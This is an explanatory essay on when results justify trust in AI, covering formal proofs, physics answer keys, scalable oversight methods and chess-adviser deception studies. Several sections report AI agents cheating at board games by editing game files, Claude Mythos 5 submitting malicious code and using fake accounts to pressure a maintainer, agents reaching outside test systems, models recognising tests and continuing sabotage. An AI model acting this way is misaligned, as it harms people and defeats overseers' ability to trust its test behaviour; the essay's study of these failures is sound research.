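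The same release included a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Most specialists believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. Specialists would probably have rejected the disproof if they had judged it by its plausibility. OpenAI asked three experts, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis, to lead the study of the disproof.

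A valid proof can still be hard to learn from. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complained that another of OpenAI's papers explained routine material at length, then introduced its central idea deep in the text without comment. Yuen would normally suspect such a paper of hiding something. The Lean proof removes that suspicion but, Yuen wrote, "doesn't give me any understanding".

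Proof checkers also find mistakes in human work. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement says what they meant. Take the theorem that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Suppose someone translating the theorem into Lean forgot to require that the three numbers be prime. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, because any such number n equals 1 + 1 + (n − 2). (The real theorem passed formal verification in November 2026.)

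Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal for research mathematics.

Checking the statements takes much less reading than checking the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader could check 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. The release also listed the axioms, or starting assumptions, behind each result, so a reader could check whether a proof had taken its own conclusion as an axiom. To guard against a bug in Lean itself, anyone can run the proofs through a second, independent checker.

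Checking a theorem's statement can take far less work than checking its proof. Anthropic's AI agents produced some 13 million lines of code to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem fits on one line. The statement of the local smoothing conjecture takes more work to check because it depends on technical definitions, such as how to measure the size of a wave, and an error in one of them could change the statement's meaning.

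A Lean check also doesn't show who deserves credit for a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees its correctness". But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI took up a research direction after learning of his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI denied doing so. Settling the dispute would require evidence of who knew what and when, which isn't in a formal proof.

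*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* makes a similar complaint about a passage in one of the company's papers that closely resembles a ten-year-old paper but doesn't cite it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the October release came with procedures for revising papers and citations, so the company can correct such omissions.

### When the model was right and the answer key was wrong

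Most calculations in theoretical physics have no formal proof, so evaluators compare a model's answer with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists. Many contributors changed details of a calculation from one of their recent papers, which gave a new answer that nobody could look up or guess. A leading expert in the specialty would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem.

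OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no hints but could search the web and run code. It got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. The problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' answers. When they looked at those problems more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to all of those problems turned out to be right.

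This is good evidence for Astra's answers because the experts found specific mistakes in their own work and did not simply defer to the model. Finding a mistake in a calculation is often easier than doing the calculation from scratch, especially when a conflicting answer suggests that there is one. But if the expert and the model had made the same mistake, such as relying on the same faulty formula in a published paper, their answers would agree and the model's would be marked correct. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

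Faulty answer keys are common. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six standard sets of test questions. For each answer marked wrong, the physicists decided whether the fault lay with the model, the grading, or the question and its official solution. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they blamed the model in only four of 152 cases. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same value.

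The table shows how the scores of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed on four of the six sets.

| Question set | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The removal of 86 questions could account for the whole rise on HLE-Physics, since the model averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the review and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The physicists had reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. If a faulty official answer matched a mistake by the model, the question stayed in and the mistake still counted as correct. CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence, because the physicists repaired 29 questions there and removed only one.

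### Right once, or right sixteen times in a row

Chandra and colleagues ran the full set of problems only once for each model and setting, so their results don't show how often Astra would get the same problem right over repeated attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of consistency on much easier questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and gave each question to a model six times.

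From the six tries at each question, they calculated the chance that four chosen at random would all be correct. If a model gets five of six right, only 5 of the 15 sets of four tries contain no wrong answer, so the chance is one in three. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a group to get the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. A model that made one mistake in 24 tries on a group would therefore score 96% for single answers but only 33% for consistency.

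The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average consistency score was 86%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The 86% score is higher than that because the mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, so asking the same model again would not expose those mistakes.

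Asking a different model may not expose these errors either. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three.

These scores don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, after Kelly and colleagues removed questions that fewer than three out of four people could solve. Nobody tested whether people could get 16 right in a row. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so models would probably be more consistent on ordinary questions. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and few of the physics problems required reading images. GPT-6 Astra took both tests, but its 83% consistency score on the easy questions doesn't measure how consistent it is at physics.

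### Chess and Go wins that don't show skill

AlphaZero and KataGo could affect the result of a game only by choosing legal moves. An AI agent that can open files and run programs may have other ways to win. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents winning positions in chess and Go and told them the games would test their playing ability. The agents played against Stockfish and KataGo, which the instructions presented as other AI agents. The agents being tested could also get help from an engine or alter the files that controlled the game.

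The share of games in which an agent tried to cheat ranged from 0% for two agents to 100% for another. In a separate chess experiment, the wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating. The original instructions asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess programs, which none could do by its own play. When the researchers instead asked about playing ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%.

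Some agents may have thought they were allowed to use an engine, since the instructions didn't explicitly forbid it. That matters for judging an agent's honesty, but much less for interpreting its wins. Suppose a strong player would win 80% of these games unaided and a weak one 20%. A win is then four times as likely to come from the strong player. If both let an engine choose their moves and always win, a win is no evidence of which one is stronger.

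Evaluators therefore need a record of what the agent did as well as the final result, or a test in which the agent can't reach the game files or outside help. Phan and colleagues point out that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent didn't take the particular opportunities they had planned. One of the two agents that never cheated in the board games cheated in every writing task.

Phan and colleagues also counted it as cheating if an agent looked at someone else's proof when it was supposed to work independently. Lean would still accept a copied proof, and the theorem would still be true. An agent that could change the formal statement would be a more serious problem, because it could prove something easier and still pass the check.

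## Does trust based on results carry over to more general AI?

People can check whether a chess engine won, a predicted protein structure was right or a proof is valid. General AI models also write software, give medical advice and carry out long tasks on computers, and the quality of this work is often harder to judge. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether good results can justify trust in such systems when nobody can follow how they work.

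### The case for trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives true results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people can justifiably believe the results of a reliable simulation without checking each step, which for a large simulation would take more than a lifetime.

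They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Someone still has to show that the process is reliable. Researchers can test a simulation against measurements, compare it with models built in other ways, look at how well similar methods have worked, and ask experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself. They also want reasons for trusting each of these checks, and admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

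A high accuracy score alone is not enough to justify trust in a system. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their ID photos. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy. Durán argues that the score gives no grounds for calling anyone a criminal, because what counts as crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's only input was photos of faces.

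The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case for trusting results in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because theory predicted that this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

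A diagnostic program that misses fewer cancers can save lives even if nobody can explain its answers. London calls a general preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring a benefit that makes up for their extra errors.

London would limit each program to the specific tasks on which researchers have tested it. A well-known example shows why. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma.

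This limit is hard to apply to general AI, because people constantly use it for new tasks. Another difficulty arises when a doctor and a program disagree. Reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that often nobody knows which one that is.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds that a model could match a natural process on every input and still work in a completely different way. Someone who needed only the outputs could ignore the difference. But in practice nobody can test every input, and knowing how a model works could help predict what it will do on the untested ones.

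The reliabilists' case is strongest when a person makes the final decision. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found compelling arguments against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Soares on plans and first attempts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, considers a much more extreme case, in which people are about to launch an AI far more capable than themselves that will take an action that decides humanity's future. They could trust it because they have checked its plan, because they understand its thinking, or because it has a long record of success on similar tasks. Soares expects all three approaches to fail.

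To show why checking the plan would fail, he imagines the AI proposing DNA sequences that supposedly code for a microscopic factory. Biologists could read every letter without being able to confirm that the factory would do what the AI claimed and nothing else. Many plans also leave decisions for later. If the AI intends to run experiments and choose its next step from the results, its plan is "less like a story and more like a tree", and approving it means trusting decisions the AI has not yet made.

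Soares accepts that a track record on similar tasks could in principle justify confidence. But he can't think of an action that is both powerful enough to matter and safe for people to practise many times. He compares the problem to choosing a dictator. A town could let Bob play dictator for a while to see whether he abuses his power, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with a real army.

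For the same reason, Soares thinks that some parts of an AI's design will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt. Developers could use a theory of how the AI thinks to predict what it will do once it can seize power, but they couldn't really test that prediction until it had the chance. A theory that has passed many tests can still fail under new conditions, as Newton's mechanics would if used to steer a spacecraft at close to the speed of light.

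This argument depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares expects that an early, very capable AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He admits he has trouble imagining a slower transition and is "not a good person to talk about" where confidence could come from in that case. If AI systems took on riskier work in small stages, their results at each stage would be some evidence about the next, but weaker evidence about the first stage at which they could prevent people from correcting them.

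People can sometimes check the work of an AI that is more capable than they are. A simple proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician could have found. Biologists have no such checker for the DNA sequences in Soares's example. They could build a small part and test it in a laboratory, but that is safe only if they can contain whatever goes wrong.

The remaining approach is to understand the AI's thinking, and Soares considers his objections to it weaker than his objections to the other two. But partial understanding may not be enough. Leela's chess network, for example, looks ahead and still gets thousands of puzzles wrong.

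### From Go to other systems

FAR AI, whose researchers beat KataGo with the ring attack, argues in *Beyond the Board* that if a program is this hard to secure in a game with fixed rules, developers should expect "even greater challenges in more complicated real-world scenarios". It is particularly concerned about AI in critical infrastructure.

The attack is only weak evidence that other systems will be harder to protect than KataGo, because the attackers had unlimited access to a frozen copy of the program. A company can limit how often someone uses its AI and block suspicious accounts. But users of a general AI model can type almost anything, so they have far more options than a Go player does.

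One reply is that many systems have no opponent. Nobody picks natural proteins to make AlphaFold fail, so a biologist who predicts their structures cares mostly about its average accuracy. But selection can concentrate a program's mistakes even when nobody is looking for them. Suppose a designer generates a million protein sequences, of which 1,000 would fold as intended. A program approves all 1,000 and wrongly approves 0.5% of the others. That adds 4,995 failures, so 83% of the approved designs won't fold as intended. Training an AI to satisfy an evaluator creates similar pressure, because it rewards any wrong answer that the evaluator mistakes for a right one.

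Another reply is that people can monitor a system and stop it when something goes wrong. This works only if they are warned in time, and KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning did not provide a timely warning during the ring attack.

Several incidents in 2026 showed the risks of poor monitoring. In one, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and investigated. AISI says the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

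AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also reached outside systems during tests. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure was that "they weren't being monitored". If Martin is right, the testers did too little monitoring, so these incidents don't show that monitoring can't work.

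Looking through records afterwards is a poor substitute, because it can miss break-ins and finds them only after they have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first examined about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. It had missed a group of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth break-in that had happened in January. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

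### Making answers easier to check

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker evaluator supervise a stronger AI. One method is to judge each step of the AI's work, not only the final answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same wrong step will fail on most other fractions. An evaluator who checks only answers would reward this mistake.

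*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites research by Lightman and colleagues, who found that supervising the steps of mathematical reasoning worked better than supervising only the outcome. For this method to work, the evaluator must be able to judge the steps, and the steps shown must be the ones that led to the answer. But an AI can give a reason that had little to do with what it did.

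In debate, another proposed method, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win in a chess position. One AI says yes and gives White's best move. The other gives Black's best reply, and they continue for ten moves in total. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion possible lines of play, but the judge assesses only the final position of the line they played. This works if each AI finds the best move at every turn, because then neither could have done better by playing differently.

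*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theory. If both AIs argue perfectly, a judge who can check only short arguments can correctly answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But real AIs make mistakes, and a false argument can be so long and complicated that nobody finds the faulty step.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do better with debate when the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. But assigning answers this way makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant chose its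 own answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed and argued for its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the debates, a critic, played by the same strong model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much adding the critic changed the judge's score, which is out of 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

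| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

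In three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

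Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. All the tasks had known answers, and nobody told the critics to deceive the judge. The study therefore shows that an honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but it doesn't show that debate would expose a capable critic that was trying to deceive.

The weakest judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but worsened those of two stronger judges by 2.8% and 3.7%. Agreement also offers little protection when both systems make the same mistake, as AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 often did.

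None of these methods solves the problem of overseeing a much more capable system. Elasky and colleagues describe a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that tested oversight in four games. Debate did best for a given difference in Elo rating, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Chess players with unreliable advisers

Chess is a convenient setting for studying bad advice, because engines can later show which moves were mistakes. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving a player a superhuman adviser whose goal is for the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the probability of each goal but not which one the adviser has. The researchers wanted to find out how high the probability of a friendly adviser must be before the player benefits from listening.

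They point out that the deceptive adviser's moves have to look good to the player, but if it recommends too many good ones to gain trust, the player may reach a winning position and no longer need advice. The friendly adviser also has difficulty convincing the player, because the best move may look strange, and a deceptive adviser can offer any argument that a friendly one can.

*Deception Chess* tested a small version of this. A player called Alex faced a chess program, advised by three stronger human players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had mostly compared the suggested moves, which he found much easier than finding good moves himself.

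The honest adviser also made mistakes. At move 21 he recommended a queen move, and a liar warned that the queen might get trapped. The liar had invented this danger to mislead Alex, but engine analysis showed that it was real. The game is weak evidence about superhuman advisers, because the advisers were only moderately stronger than Alex and the program played so badly that one liar never got a chance to do serious damage.

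*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) used AI agents instead. Four agents played as a team against Stockfish set to a rating of 2200, discussing each move and voting on it. In some games, one agent was an imposter that argued for weak moves. The researchers also tested warning every agent that there might be an imposter. The table shows the median final evaluation over 20 games, in pawns. A single agent playing alone scored 0.

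| | No imposter | One imposter |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +1.98 | −1.16 |
| Warning | +0.47 | +0.72 |

One imposter among four was enough to turn an advantage into a disadvantage. When there was an imposter, the warning improved the group's result by 1.88 pawns because suspicion protected it from bad advice. When there wasn't, the warning worsened its result by 1.51 pawns because suspicion made it use good advice less well. On these figures, a warning is worthwhile only if the chance of an imposter is above about 45%, though this is a rough estimate because the figures are medians from 20 games.

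### Five conditions for relying on results

People came to trust chess engines under unusually favourable conditions. Chess games have clear outcomes, testers can play many of them, and a loss does almost no harm. Test games also resemble the games people use the engines for, and an engine plays the same way whether or not someone is testing it. General AI meets these conditions for only some tasks.

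A reader's comment published by Asimov Press argues that a chess program can prove its strength by winning, but an AI with a scientific theory that nobody can understand may have no comparable way to show that it is right. Whether an AI can show this depends more on the claim than on the AI. If an AI says that a molecule cures a disease, doctors can run a trial without understanding its reasoning. If it recommends an economic policy, the effects may take years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened under a different policy.

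The number of trials limits what testers can conclude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of AISI's test in nine of 43 runs. That is enough to reveal a serious problem, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 36%. Even 43 runs without a failure would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 7%. To show that it was probably below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run took an hour to review, one expert would need 75 working weeks to review them all, and a new version of the model might be out by then.

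Failures do much more harm outside games. Durán recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses because of software errors. With AI agents, even the tests can do harm, as the incidents at AISI and Anthropic showed. David Wu could improve KataGo by studying the games it lost, and its losses harmed nobody. Developers can't collect examples of successful attacks on power grids in the same way, so they have to use simulations.

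A simulation helps only if it is realistic enough. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Some of the disagreement may have been the doctors' fault, but the American results could not show whether it was. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

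Test results justify trust only if a system behaves the same way in use as it did when tested, which was hardly a concern with earlier programs. AlphaFold receives a protein sequence, which doesn't indicate whether the request comes from CASP or from a drug company. An AI agent reads instructions, files and web pages, and may find signs in them that it is being tested.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports that when AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could come from better training or from the models recognising the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree on which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

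A model's test results can improve just because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of situations that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see attacks in 2% of runs. If the next version recognises 95%, they will see attacks in only 1%, although the model is just as dangerous in real use.

However, a model's statements about being in a test may not explain its behaviour. AISI found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They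 found similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Good behaviour in a test is therefore hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models, but AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might miss this. In a later round, AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI urged caution about these results too, partly because models were getting better at recognising tests.

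Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real, because a model that reaches this conclusion for invalid reasons could also reach it outside a test.
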